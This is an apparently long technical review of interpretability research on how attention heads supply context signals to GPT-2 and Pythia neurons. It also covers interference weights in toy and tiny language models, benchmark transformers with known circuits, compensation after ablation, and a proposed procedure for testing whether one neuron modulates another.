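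Tokens in real text are not independent. A legal document uses legal words throughout, and a list may have many lines without a "the". The formula also implies only that D settles near the average for one kind of text, and different kinds of text could have different averages.

Gibson therefore measured D on real text, replacing the current token with "the" each time so that the query depended only on position. Within each text, D was moderately stable. Across 1,000 web texts, it clustered around a central value, though more tightly for some heads than others. D varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8 because their attention depends on how many stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") are nearby. Program code gave outlying values for heads 6 and 8, and in head 2, D settled at a different level for a Java text than for prose.

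### The calibration text

Gibson ran the model on one text with an average density of stop words and recorded D for each of the six heads. He then used these six values for all other texts. The current token was always "the", at the position halfway through the longest text the model can process.

The method is therefore not entirely weight-based. An earlier post of his, *Positional kernels of attention heads*, acknowledges that finding the circuit the model effectively uses requires some information about its input, because D is a property of the text. But the calibration text supplies only a scale for each head, not examples of what a neuron responds to, and the method can find neurons that never fire on that text.

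The weights give a contribution for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that a small sample of text would miss. Searching for a neuron's strongest activations, by contrast, gives results that depend on which texts are searched.

### One contribution per token

With D fixed, the contextual input to a neuron becomes:

context input = Σ pos(i) × c(xᵢ)

The contribution c(t) is a fixed number for each token t in the vocabulary:

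c(t) = Σ contentₕ(t) × (**u** · **o**ₕ(t)) / (Dₕ × s)

The second sum runs over the six heads. The vector **o**ₕ(t) is what head h would write if it attended only to token t. **u** is the neuron's input vector, Dₕ is the calibration value, and s is the LayerNorm scale before the neurons. Each term has the same form as the shift from one neuron to another, except that a token in the text replaces the earlier neuron.

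Gibson calls this approximation the contextual circuit. It also replaces the six slightly different kernels with one median kernel, treats s as depending only on the current token and its position, and computes the vector for each earlier token as if that token were at the current position.

The following example uses invented contributions and a simpler kernel that gives each of the last 50 tokens a weight of 0.02. For some neuron, "colour" contributes 10, "favour" 8, "color" −10, and every other token 0.

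| Words in the last 50 tokens | Context input |
|---|---|
| "colour" twice, "favour" once | 0.02 × (10 + 10 + 8) = 0.56 |
| "colour" once | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 |
| "colour" once, "color" once | 0.02 × (10 − 10) = 0 |
| "color" twice | 0.02 × (−10 − 10) = −0.40 |

No single word has much effect, so the neuron responds to evidence accumulated over many words. With an exponential kernel, a word 5 tokens back would count about two and a half times as much as one 50 tokens back, and the input would fade gradually after the text changed.

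Word order matters only through this fading, so the six heads provide a weighted bag of words. That is enough to detect a language, a spelling style or a subject. It would be much less useful for telling whether the current token is inside a quotation, since that depends on the order of the quotation marks.

### The likeness to naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is a simple method for sorting texts, long used in spam filters. To decide between Commonwealth and American English, it starts with the odds before reading the text and adds a number for each word:

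log odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(word | Commonwealth) / P(word | American)]

If "colour" is 20 times as common in Commonwealth text as in American text, it adds ln 20, about 3.0, to the log-odds that the text is Commonwealth. If "favour" is 15 times as common, it adds 2.7. Together they multiply the odds by 300. If "color" is 20 times as common in American text, it subtracts 3.0. The method is naive because it treats the words as independent once the type of text is known.

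A neuron with the context input above also adds a fixed number for each word and compares the total with a threshold. Its bias corresponds to the prior odds. Gibson uses this analogy to explain why negative contributions can matter as much as positive ones, since "color" is as informative about spelling as "colour".

The main difference is that naive Bayes adds up the evidence, while the six heads average it. If two passages have the same mix of words but one is twice as long, naive Bayes will give a more confident classification for the longer one. The neuron's input will be about the same for both once they are much longer than the kernel. Very short texts are an exception because, for roughly the first 50 tokens, the heads put much of their attention on the special marker that opens the text. This dilutes the contribution of the other tokens, so the input is weaker when there is little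 evidence, as it would be in naive Bayes.

It is also unclear how close the contributions are to log probability ratios. Training adjusted them to help predict the next token, and a neuron can do that without estimating the odds correctly. One could check by counting words in labelled British and American text and comparing the resulting log ratios with the contributions.

### Selecting and labelling the neurons

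GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For each of the 3,072 first-layer neurons, Gibson ranked the tokens' contributions by size, ignoring the sign, and took the 20th largest. He kept the neuron if this value was above a threshold, which was 5.0 for the published list. Using the 20th largest value stops a neuron from qualifying because of a few outliers. The list contains about 150 neurons, or 5% of the layer.

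*Positional kernels of attention heads* used the single largest contribution instead, with the same threshold, and kept about 100 neurons. The newer rule kept more, though one might have expected fewer. This may be partly because it also counts large negative contributions, but the two versions may also scale the contributions differently.

Neither rule takes into account how often a token occurs. A neuron could pass because of 20 tokens that hardly ever appear, and some of the selected neurons do have lists of "glitch tokens", odd fragments that look like noise. Other neurons could fail despite tracking a context well. If every common word of a language contributed 2, a passage in that language would give a context input of about 2, far more than in the spelling example, but the neuron would not qualify. Ranking neurons by how much their context input varies between real texts would avoid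 both problems, but would need a larger sample of text.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, labeled each neuron based on its 50 largest contributions. The labels cover subjects such as cooking, cryptocurrency, American football and legal statutes. Gibson told the model to drop glitch neurons and offensive ones, and he separately excluded neurons associated with social stereotypes, so the list looks tidy partly because of filtering. The labels also describe contributions, not activations, so they are guesses about when a neuron fires.

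### Neurons 704 and 300

Neuron 704 is Gibson's main example. Its largest positive contributions include "British", "London", "colour", "favour", "centre" and "whilst", and its most negative ones include "color", "favor", "center", "Texas", "gotten" and "baseball". It fires on Commonwealth English and did not fire on the calibration text.

Some of the positive tokens are word fragments, such as "recogn" and "emphas". This is probably because GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "recognize" but splits "recognise" into pieces, so the fragment is evidence of Commonwealth spelling. The full word "recognize" is among the negative tokens.

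"BBC", "NHS" and "Liverpool" also make positive contributions in the list, so the neuron tracks more than spelling. An American article about British hospitals would raise its activation despite the American spelling. French names have a similar effect on the French neuron in Pythia.

Neuron 300 responds to nearly the same words, and the two neurons share a single entry in DeepSeek-R1's list. According to an earlier version of the analysis, their output vectors point in opposite directions and might partly cancel, which would keep their total output from getting too large.

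This is arithmetically possible if the neurons have different thresholds. Suppose one starts to fire at a context input of 0 and the other at 2, each passes on the amount above its threshold, and their output vectors are exact opposites. At an input of 1, only the first neuron fires, and the total is 1. At 4, they give 4 and −2, for a total of 2. At 6, they give 6 and −4, again for a total of 2. Later neurons would therefore receive a signal that levels off, which is useful because a context signal that keeps growing can eventually make a target neuron fire without its phrase.

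This is only a possibility, and testing it would require the two neurons' biases, the lengths of their output vectors and their activations on the same texts. But the opposite outputs already suggest a problem for ablation, because removing one neuron of such a pair could shift later neurons a lot even if the two together normally have little effect.

### How accurate the approximation is

As a final check, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 random web texts with "the" as the current token. He multiplied the actual combined output of the six heads by each context neuron's input vector and compared the result with the formula's estimate. The median correlation across the context neurons was 0.9485. The median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426, so for a typical neuron the errors had about 14% of the variance of the true values.

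With a correlation of 0.9485, rescaling the estimates and adding a constant would leave only about 10% of the variance unexplained. The two medians may come from different neurons, but the gap is consistent with the small systematic bias that Gibson found in some neurons and could not explain. The approximation is better at ranking texts than at estimating the exact input.

These figures cover only the six heads' contribution. Whether the neuron fires also depends on the current token, the other six heads and the bias. The earlier version of the analysis included estimates of these other inputs for neuron 1710, which responds to religious text. Its estimates of the neuron's total input roughly followed the real values and tended to fall on the same side of the threshold, but individual estimates were off by about 0.5. With a kernel that gives nearby tokens a weight of 0.02, a token with a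 contribution of 5 adds only 0.1, so this error is as large as the effect of five such tokens.

Neuron 1710 also shows the effect of a poor calibration text most clearly. On the Bible, the formula systematically underestimated the context input, which Gibson attributes to the book's unusual density of stop words. If a head's real denominator is 0.8 but the calibration value is 1, a true contribution of 0.5 is estimated as 0.4. If all six heads were off by the same factor, the estimate would change in strength but not in sign. If some denominators are too high and others too low, as they may be on the Bible, the result depends on which heads matter most to the neuron.

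Gibson suggests choosing a calibration text from the domain of interest, such as program code, or grouping texts by their denominators and using a separate set for each group. Either should help, but both require deciding in advance which kinds of text matter.

### Rotary position encodings

The method does not transfer directly to Pythia or to many newer models, because they use rotary position encodings. These models rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, rather than adding a position vector to the residual stream. Some pairs turn by one radian per token, while others turn by less than a thousandth of a radian.

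The score then depends on the token and its distance together, so it can't be split into a position part and a content part. Gibson points out that a head could favour one token over another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models did not rule this out. The simple formula therefore can't yet explain how attention heads supply the German signal in Pythia 70M.

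This may be less of a problem for heads that summarise a long stretch of text. If such a head relies mainly on the pairs that turn slowly, its scores will hardly change over 50 tokens, and a content factor that ignores position might work well enough. Models such as T5, which instead add a distance-based number to each score, are easier to analyse than GPT-2 because their scores split exactly into a content part and a position part.

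*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead adds up a head's attention to all copies of a token in a given text and multiplies the total by one average vector for that token. This does not assume that position and content are separable, but it requires the head's attention pattern on that text. The approximation ignores any difference between the token's average vector and its vector in this context. In GPT-2's first layer, that difference comes only from position, but in later layers the vector may also carry information about the surrounding text.

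### Context without an earlier neuron

In GPT-2's first layer, attention heads can shift a neuron's input much as the German neuron does in Pythia. The stream that the neuron reads contains both their output and the vector for the current token, so its pre-activation is approximately:

z = current token + context input + b

where the first term also includes the position and the output of the other heads. A neuron whose context input outweighs the rest is a context neuron. If the current token outweighs the rest, the neuron detects a word or part of one, and the context input raises or lowers its response.

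Suppose a neuron has a bias of −3, the token "football" adds 2.5, and the context input is 1 in British text and −1 in American text. The pre-activation is then 0.5 in British text and −1.5 in American text, which gives outputs of 0.35 and −0.10. If the neuron also responds to an unrelated token from program code, code could provide a different context input that makes the neuron easier or harder to activate on that token.

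In principle, this route is also more flexible than a shift from a single context neuron. The current token determines the query, so the heads can attend to different earlier words when the current token is "football" than when it is the code token. The context input could then raise the neuron's response to one meaning and lower its response to the other in the same passage. Gibson found that the kernels depend only weakly on the current token, but he selected neurons and tested the formula with "the" as the current token. He showed that many first-layer neurons receive a substantial context input, but not how it changes their response to particular words.

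The same mechanism could affect polysemantic neurons that are too early in the model for a mid-layer context neuron to influence, such as neuron 111 in Pythia 70M, which reads the output of the layer 0 attention heads.

### A context neuron with several meanings

Neuron 1621 shows why the labels should be read with caution. DeepSeek-R1 labeled it "Military History" and rated it highly coherent, based on tokens such as "battle", "troops", "Captain" and "wounded". The interpretation in the earlier version of the analysis was more tentative. The list there included years from both world wars and the name "Sherman", which could refer to the American Civil War general or the Second World War tank. The negative contributions seemed to come from text about the 21st century.

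The neuron may therefore combine two features, war and the absence of modern vocabulary. Suppose text about war contributes 1 on average, modern text contributes −1, and the two effects add up:

| Text | Context input |
|---|---|
| History of a war | 1 |
| News about a current war | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| History unrelated to war | 0 |
| Other current news | −1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron fires only for the history of wars, so it has a single clear meaning. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 gives it several meanings, because it then also fires for current wars and for unrelated history. The list of contributions does not change. DeepSeek-R1's summary also leaves out the negative tokens as generic, which hides the evidence for the second feature.

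Neuron 1292 may be a stronger case. Its label is "Health and Nutrition", and DeepSeek-R1 again classifies it as coherent, but its largest contributions include "immigrants", "coins", "rivers" and "apartments" alongside "protein" and "cholesterol". It might respond to anything that people count or measure, or it might be polysemantic. Finding out would require measuring its activations on a wide range of text.

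If neuron 1621 is polysemantic, a history book unrelated to war could shift the input of a later war-detecting neuron by the same amount as text about war. The later neuron might still distinguish the two by using the attention heads' output directly.

### Effects on later neurons

Gibson does not trace how the context neurons affect later neurons. He neither switches them off nor measures how the model's predictions depend on them. There is therefore good evidence of how context reaches GPT-2 Small's first-layer neurons, but this study provides no evidence that the context neurons gate polysemantic neurons in later layers.

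The eleven layers after neuron 704's contain 33,792 neurons that could read its output. Researchers could calculate from the weights how much neuron 704 directly shifts each one, as for the German neuron. Measuring its importance would be harder because the six heads' output remains in the residual stream. Later neurons can pick up evidence of Commonwealth spelling from that output without neuron 704, so ablating it would remove only part of the evidence.

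## Telling real connections from interference in toy models

The dot product between a context neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector determines the shift, but not whether the shift is useful to the model. There are 4,096 neurons in the layers after L3N669. If their input vectors pointed in random directions in the 512-dimensional residual stream, the one best aligned with L3N669's output vector would still have a cosine of about 0.17, positive or negative. With the activation, vector length and scale from the earlier worked example, that gives a shift of about 1.3, which is enough to push a neuron over its threshold. Ranking later neurons by dot product will therefore always produce plausible targets.

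Researchers at Anthropic use the term "interference weight" for a connection that arises only from shared dimensions. They have studied these weights in toy networks, where they know the correct connections, and in a language model small enough that they can measure how individual connections affect the loss.

### How interference weights arise

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the connections, rather than the features, of Elhage and colleagues' toy network ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The network's task is to output every feature unchanged, so ideally each feature would connect to itself with weight 1 and to every other feature with weight 0. The actual connections are the entries of WᵀW. These are virtual weights, each combining what one unit writes with what another reads. The dot product between two neurons is also a virtual weight.

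Their first network has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present on 2% of inputs. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 should be 1 and the other 9,900 should be 0, but 20 dimensions are too few for this. If every feature's direction has length 1, the matrix of virtual weights, WᵀW, has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to 100. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same sum. The 100 entries that should be 1 contribute 100, leaving at least 400 for the 9,900 that should be 0, so the typical (root-mean-square) size of those entries is at least 0.2. Training can change which features interfere, but it can bring the total below 400 only by dropping or shrinking features.

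A large interference weight is not always harmful. In the pentagon arrangement described earlier, each feature has a weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two features. When only one feature is present, the 0.31 weights cause false readings that a bias has to remove, while the ReLU sets the −0.81 readings to 0. The −0.81 weights do harm only when two features are present at once.

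Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is a weight's observed value minus its ideal value. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it on its own does not raise the loss. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.9, the interference is −0.1 under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second because removing it would raise the loss.

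### What the toy results rest on

The note's first takeaway is that toy models can demonstrate interference weights and that real models probably have them too. When the researchers trained the toy network twice from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the weights from features to token scores in two one-layer transformers, and this resemblance is the evidence for interference weights in real models.

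The researchers stopped training the first toy model early because this matched the transformer better. Even then, the real weights could be told apart from the interference by size alone, whereas in the transformer the two overlapped for some features, such as one for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). They therefore built a second network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and trained it to approximate ReLU(Ax + v) for a sparse random matrix A. This reproduced the overlap, but they found no settings that kept all the desired behaviour when they trained the network to convergence. The toy models show that crowding many features into few dimensions can produce these patterns, though something else might produce them in a transformer.

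Olah and colleagues' second takeaway is that interference has several reasonable definitions, and that scores needing little compute might stand in for those needing a lot. Ten million features would have 100 trillion pairs, far too many to remove one at a time. They tested four substitutes in the toy network: the size of the weight, its average effect on the target, that effect weighted by the target's activity, and how often the weight has any effect. These scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they kept than by how many real weights they found.

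That measure adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which could differ from the effect of removing them together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a test of removing them together in a toy model from the same note. The test keeps only the k highest-ranked weights and sets the rest to 0. With the paper's own ranking, the pruned network reached a lower loss than the intact one, so at least some of the interference was raising the loss.

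The third takeaway is that there is much more to learn from toy models. In one of the note's unfinished experiments, which bears directly on context neurons, the researchers trained a network on two sets of 100 features that never occurred together, much like features of German and features of program code. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because a connection between features that never occur together doesn't increase the loss, so training doesn't shrink it. Similarly, L3N669 could have a strongly negative weight to a neuron for a Python keyword without affecting it in practice.

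Overlap between features can be useful when they often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small networks that arrange correlated features so that each one helps to reconstruct the others. If German and a German trigram overlap like this, the German signal raises the trigram's readout in the texts where the trigram is most likely. A connection that comes from shared dimensions can lower the loss, so a lower loss does not show that the model has a separate circuit for the connection.

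Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

### Measuring weights in a tiny language model

In the follow-up study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested the idea on text with a one-layer transformer of about 2.9 million parameters. It has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, 4 attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code, and its loss was still falling when they stopped. The model has no LayerNorm, so each virtual weight is a fixed product of the model's matrices.

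The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a separately trained network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and token scores, including those that pass through attention. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, none of which connects two neurons.

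They avoid neurons because, they say, each one contributes to several features "in a context-dependent fashion". They take this premise from earlier work on polysemanticity and did not measure how any neuron's contribution varies with context.

They scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w that leads straight to a token's score, it is

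effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the unit the weight comes from and p is the probability the model gives the token. A large weight is ineffective if the token is never plausible when the source is active, because p is then close to 0.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. If the weight adds c to a token's score, removing it changes the loss at that point by

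ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)) + c if the token is correct

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)) if it is not.

Suppose c is 1 and p is 1%. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.006 when the token is wrong and raises it by 0.994 when the token is right, so the weight is helpful overall if the token is right more than about one time in 160. Because a weight that usually does slight harm can still be helpful overall, the researchers needed about a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of each weight they sampled.

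The main example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

Units that track a language can have the same problem. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens. Someone who inferred its function from those weights would mistake it for an Arabic feature. By contrast, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text are sensible and helpful.

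### How much of the model is interference

The researchers estimated the overall shares of helpful and harmful weights from a random sample of 7,765. On average, 47.6% were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, though many of the averages were too close to 0 to be sure of the sign. The total harm from the harmful weights in the sample was only about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of all the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%.

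Removing the least effective 70% of weights all at once raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by effectiveness worked far better than choosing by size.

In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, but the moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones. If the same holds for neurons, a context neuron's strongest effects are probably real, but we would have to test separately whether its moderate effects help.

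The study also includes a small example of context working together with a threshold. One feature fires on newlines, mostly in repeated declarations in code. Input through attention indicates that the surrounding text is this kind of code, but it does so on other whitespace tokens as well as on newlines. Strong negative weights from those other tokens keep the feature off there. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from the token's position and are misleading, because input through attention almost exactly cancels them. A large weight can therefore have little effect even when its source and target are both active.

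These results do not transfer directly to L3N669. A one-layer model has no later neurons for a context neuron to affect, and the transcoder still has some polysemantic features. The weights from tokens to features, which are the most like a shift, were generally less effective and less helpful than weights that lead straight to token scores, but size, effectiveness and helpfulness were related in a similar way.

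Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the weight matrices themselves into simple parts. They applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, close in size to Pythia 70M. However, Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether the method separates real connections from interference in a model where the interference is known.

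### Transformers with known circuits

Ordinary language models are not trained to have a particular circuit, so helpfulness is the closest thing to a right answer for them. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made transformers with intended circuits. They started from short programs for simple tasks, such as tracking how often a token has appeared so far. An existing tool can compile such programs into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are 0 and the features do not share dimensions. The researchers therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same steps in chosen attention heads and MLPs.

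The training swaps intermediate results between runs. Suppose a program computes a + b in one step and adds c in the next. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, it gives 9. If we replace the result of the first step with the one from a run on 5, 1 and 7, the program gives 6 + 4 = 10. To tie one part of the transformer to the a + b step, the researchers made the same swap with that part's output and trained the transformer to answer 10 as well.

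Swaps of this kind still allow parts with no assigned step to influence the answer, and such parts often did when the researchers trained with these swaps alone. To prevent this, the researchers used a stricter version that also swaps the outputs of unassigned parts and penalises any change in the answer. The main 16 models passed both kinds of swap test on all validation inputs. Setting the unassigned parts to 0 still changed some answers, so the intended circuit may not fully explain the models' answers, although the researchers regard this type of ablation as unreliable.

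When the true circuit is known, a search method can be scored by having it rank all the connections in the model. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which parts to mask. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no significant difference.

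Each of these models performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained several hand-written circuits into one model and made them share an MLP. Their four tasks include checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. They also changed the strict swaps to replace a random set of the unassigned parts, half of them on average, because the others might compensate if only one were replaced at a time.

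Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped some neurons in these models would become polysemantic but ran out of time to check, so it is unknown whether any did. The intended circuits specify only whole heads and MLPs, so each task could have its own neurons within the shared MLP. The researchers could have forced the tasks to use the same neurons but wanted sharing to arise from training.

In this design, the first token of each input is a known context signal that identifies the task, and an attention head is meant to read it. If some neurons in the shared MLP serve two tasks, researchers could test whether this signal determines when those neurons fire.

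### Compensation after ablation

A real connection can look weak if later components compensate for its removal, as McGrath and colleagues observed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that this compensation occurs throughout ordinary training text, though it is incomplete and noisy.

Removing attention heads can understate their contribution because other heads compensate, as a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small shows. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads that mainly supply the name, and the lead fell only to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the same three heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead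 fell by a further 0.57.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers another explanation, in which the later components already respond to the earlier one in the normal model. Some of them push against it, and removing it also removes their reason to push. To test this, the researchers changed the signal of a few important neurons in steps while larger models judged statements true or false. In the normal range, a later component's contribution to the verdict followed an approximately straight line:

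contribution = baseline + slope × signal

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from 0, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Seven heads in the GPT-2 circuit also followed a line, all with opposing slopes. The backups contributed 0.57 before any ablation, which fits this account better than the idea that they were completely dormant. Whichever explanation is right, the damage from an ablation includes both the loss of the component and the response of everything after it.

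### Testing a suspected context neuron

The methods above suggest a five-step procedure for testing whether a context neuron really modulates a later neuron. Each step guards against a different error. No published study appears to have applied all five to a context neuron.

The first step is to rank the candidates by the dot product of the context neuron's output vector with each later neuron's input vector. Ranking by absolute value includes the neurons it suppresses, and starting from the weights guards against choosing only neurons that look related to the context. Comparing each cosine with those of random neurons in the same layer allows for ordinary crowding. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* used 2,000 random neurons for each comparison, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with measured connection strength. The ranking is only a shortlist. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), some strong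 connections in the weights also appeared in the circuit for a particular prompt, but the tokens with the strongest weights to one feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were unrelated to what that feature responds to.

**2. Check that both neurons are active on real text.** This guards against large weights between neurons that never matter at the same time, such as a German neuron and a neuron for a Python keyword. A simple count of shared activations would wrongly reject suppression, however, because a suppressed target is inactive exactly when the context neuron is active. It is better to ask what the target would have done without the shift, as Turner and colleagues did for their features. For a GELU neuron, the measure is

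average of |GELU(z) − GELU(z − shift)|

over a large sample of text, where z is the target's pre-activation. This counts a suppressed target if it would otherwise have fired, and ignores one that stays far below its threshold either way.

**3. Ablating the context neuron.** This step is to set the context neuron to its average activation on other text and record how the target neuron's activation and the loss change. The first two steps use only weights and recorded activations, so they can't show what the rest of the model does when the context signal disappears. Ablation helps avoid mistaking two neurons that respond to the same text for cause and effect.

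Lowering the context neuron in stages also helps. In the earlier example, the target outputs 0.84, 0 and −0.16 on the trigram at shifts of 2, 1 and 0. A straight line between the first and last values would give 0.34 in the middle. The bend in the response shows that the context is moving the target across its threshold. If the target were already far above the threshold, its response would be nearly straight, and the context would add to its output without determining whether it fires.

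**4. Patching only the path between the two neurons.** This method subtracts the shift from the target's input and leaves the context neuron's output unchanged for every other part of the model. It guards against compensation and effects that reach the target by other routes. Suppose the target is in layer 5, and a layer 4 neuron adds 1.5 to the target's input once the German neuron is off. After a full ablation, the target's input on the trigram is −4 + 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 and its output is still 0.35, so the German neuron seems to matter less than it does. With only the path patched, the input is −4 + 3 = −1 and the output is −0.16.

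For L3N669, this problem affects only targets in layer 5. Pythia's attention heads and MLPs run in parallel, so no other component lies between layer 3 and a layer 4 neuron at the same token. A full ablation can still change the LayerNorm scale, so the patch should hold it fixed. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, their score for finding the backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

The same patch can show whether the connection helps the model. This involves measuring the loss with the path cut, on all kinds of text where the context neuron is active and not just on the phrases that suggested the connection. If the loss falls or stays the same, the connection is interference by the loss definition, however strongly it moves the target. Components after the target may also compensate for the cut, so it helps to repeat the measurement with their outputs held at normal values. Effects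 as small as those in Turner and colleagues' model would take a great deal of text to measure, so the test is practical for a shortlist but hardly for all 4,096 candidates.

**5. Comparison with random neurons matched for activity.** Almost any disturbance changes later neurons a little. To avoid mistaking this general effect for a specific connection, researchers can repeat the ablation and the patch with other neurons from the context neuron's layer that are about as active on the same text and write vectors of similar length. They can do the same with random targets that fire about as often as the suspected one. Gong and colleagues matched their controls even more closely. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 most similar to the main heads in depth and in the damage and output change caused by removal. Removing these sets identified the backups with an average score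 of 0.40, which is no better than chance.

Testing many candidates also produces false positives. If 1% of unrelated neurons pass a test by luck, about 41 of the 4,096 will pass. Researchers should therefore choose the shortlist using one set of texts and test it on another.

If groups of neurons detect each trigram together, testing one target neuron at a time may show almost no effect. Cutting the paths to the whole group would reveal their combined effect, but this can mislead if two members cancel each other out, as GPT-2's neurons 704 and 300 might. Braun and colleagues guard against this in their own method by requiring that the model still work when they remove any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. A simpler version of this check would be to cut the paths to random subsets of the group.

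Researchers could use benchmark transformers to measure how often the whole procedure gets the right answer, but the current ones aren't detailed enough. Researchers would have to assign the context signal to one neuron and the steps it controls to a few others, and then apply the strict swaps to single neurons. They could then score the procedure by how highly it ranks the known connections. The model would also need enough tasks that they have to share neurons, since four small tasks may fit on separate neurons and cause little interference.

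## What a neuron's activation means when context changes its effect

Someone who sees a neuron with an activation of 0.84 may want to know what caused the activation, what it shows about the text, or how it affects the model's prediction. These are separate questions, and context can change the answer to each.

### Cause, indication and effect

The target neuron from the earlier worked example has a bias of −4. In German text, the trigram adds 3 to its pre-activation and the German neuron adds 2, so the target outputs 0.84. The activation depends on both inputs, because the target would stay below its threshold if either input were missing. A list of passages that activate the target would reveal the trigram, but the German neuron's effect would be easy to miss because nearly every passage on the list would be German.

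What the activation indicates is a matter of probability. Suppose a code neuron adds 2 in program code, so the target also fires for the code phrase there, and it fires equally often in German and in code. The table gives invented probabilities for what is present when the activation is 0.84:

| Text | Trigram | Code phrase | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| German prose | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Program code | 2% | 90% | 8% |
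| Equal mix of the two | 48.5% | 45.5% | 6% |

Judging from the target neuron's activation alone, the trigram and the code phrase are about equally likely. If we also know which kind of text the model is reading, the activation is almost as informative as that of a dedicated detector.

Bayes' rule shows that context can matter in two ways:

P(feature | activation, text type) ∝ P(activation | feature, text type) × P(feature | text type)

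A context neuron shifts the pre-activation, which changes the second-to-last factor, how readily the feature produces this activation. The last factor is how common the feature is in that kind of text, and it can vary without a context neuron. For example, German trigrams are rare in code whether or not the model has a context neuron. A neuron can therefore indicate different things in German text and in code without any modulation, so finding such a neuron is not evidence of modulation.

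The target's effect on the prediction also depends on the text, even though it writes 0.84 times the same output vector each time. Suppose this output adds 1 to the score of "Herren". If the model gives "Herren" a probability of 50%, the probability rises to 73%. In program code, where the probability might start at 0.1%, it rises only to 0.27%. The same output may also push a later neuron over its threshold in German but leave it far below in code. For a gated neuron, even the sign of the activation can change with context.

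Any change in the target's activation also affects everything that overlaps with its output vector. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this in Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders to find features, grouped them by meaning, and counted how many groups each neuron was strongly connected to. They then switched neurons off or amplified them, and measured how far the predictions moved towards words associated with the connected groups. Neurons connected to more groups generally moved the predictions more. A few were connected to over 500 groups. Amplifying these had a very large effect, but switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections. Amplification may push a neuron beyond the values it reaches on real text, so the measured effects may be larger than its usual ones. For the German example, the results suggest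 that raising the target's activation on a trigram would also promote some tokens that belong with the code phrase.

### Top examples depend on the dataset

A common way to label a neuron is to find the passages in a large collection of text that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can go wrong. In BERT, an early Google language model that reads the text on both sides of a word, neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection they tried, but the meaning was different each time. Across the collections, they found about 2.5 patterns per neuron.

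Their "neurons" are entries of the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a whole sentence, not MLP neurons, so the figure of 2.5 may not carry over to the neurons in Pythia or GPT-2. The two causes they give could apply more widely. These are the geometry of BERT's vectors and the narrow range of possible English sentences that common text collections cover. They saw the same illusion with linear combinations of neurons, so replacing neurons with other directions does not by itself avoid it.

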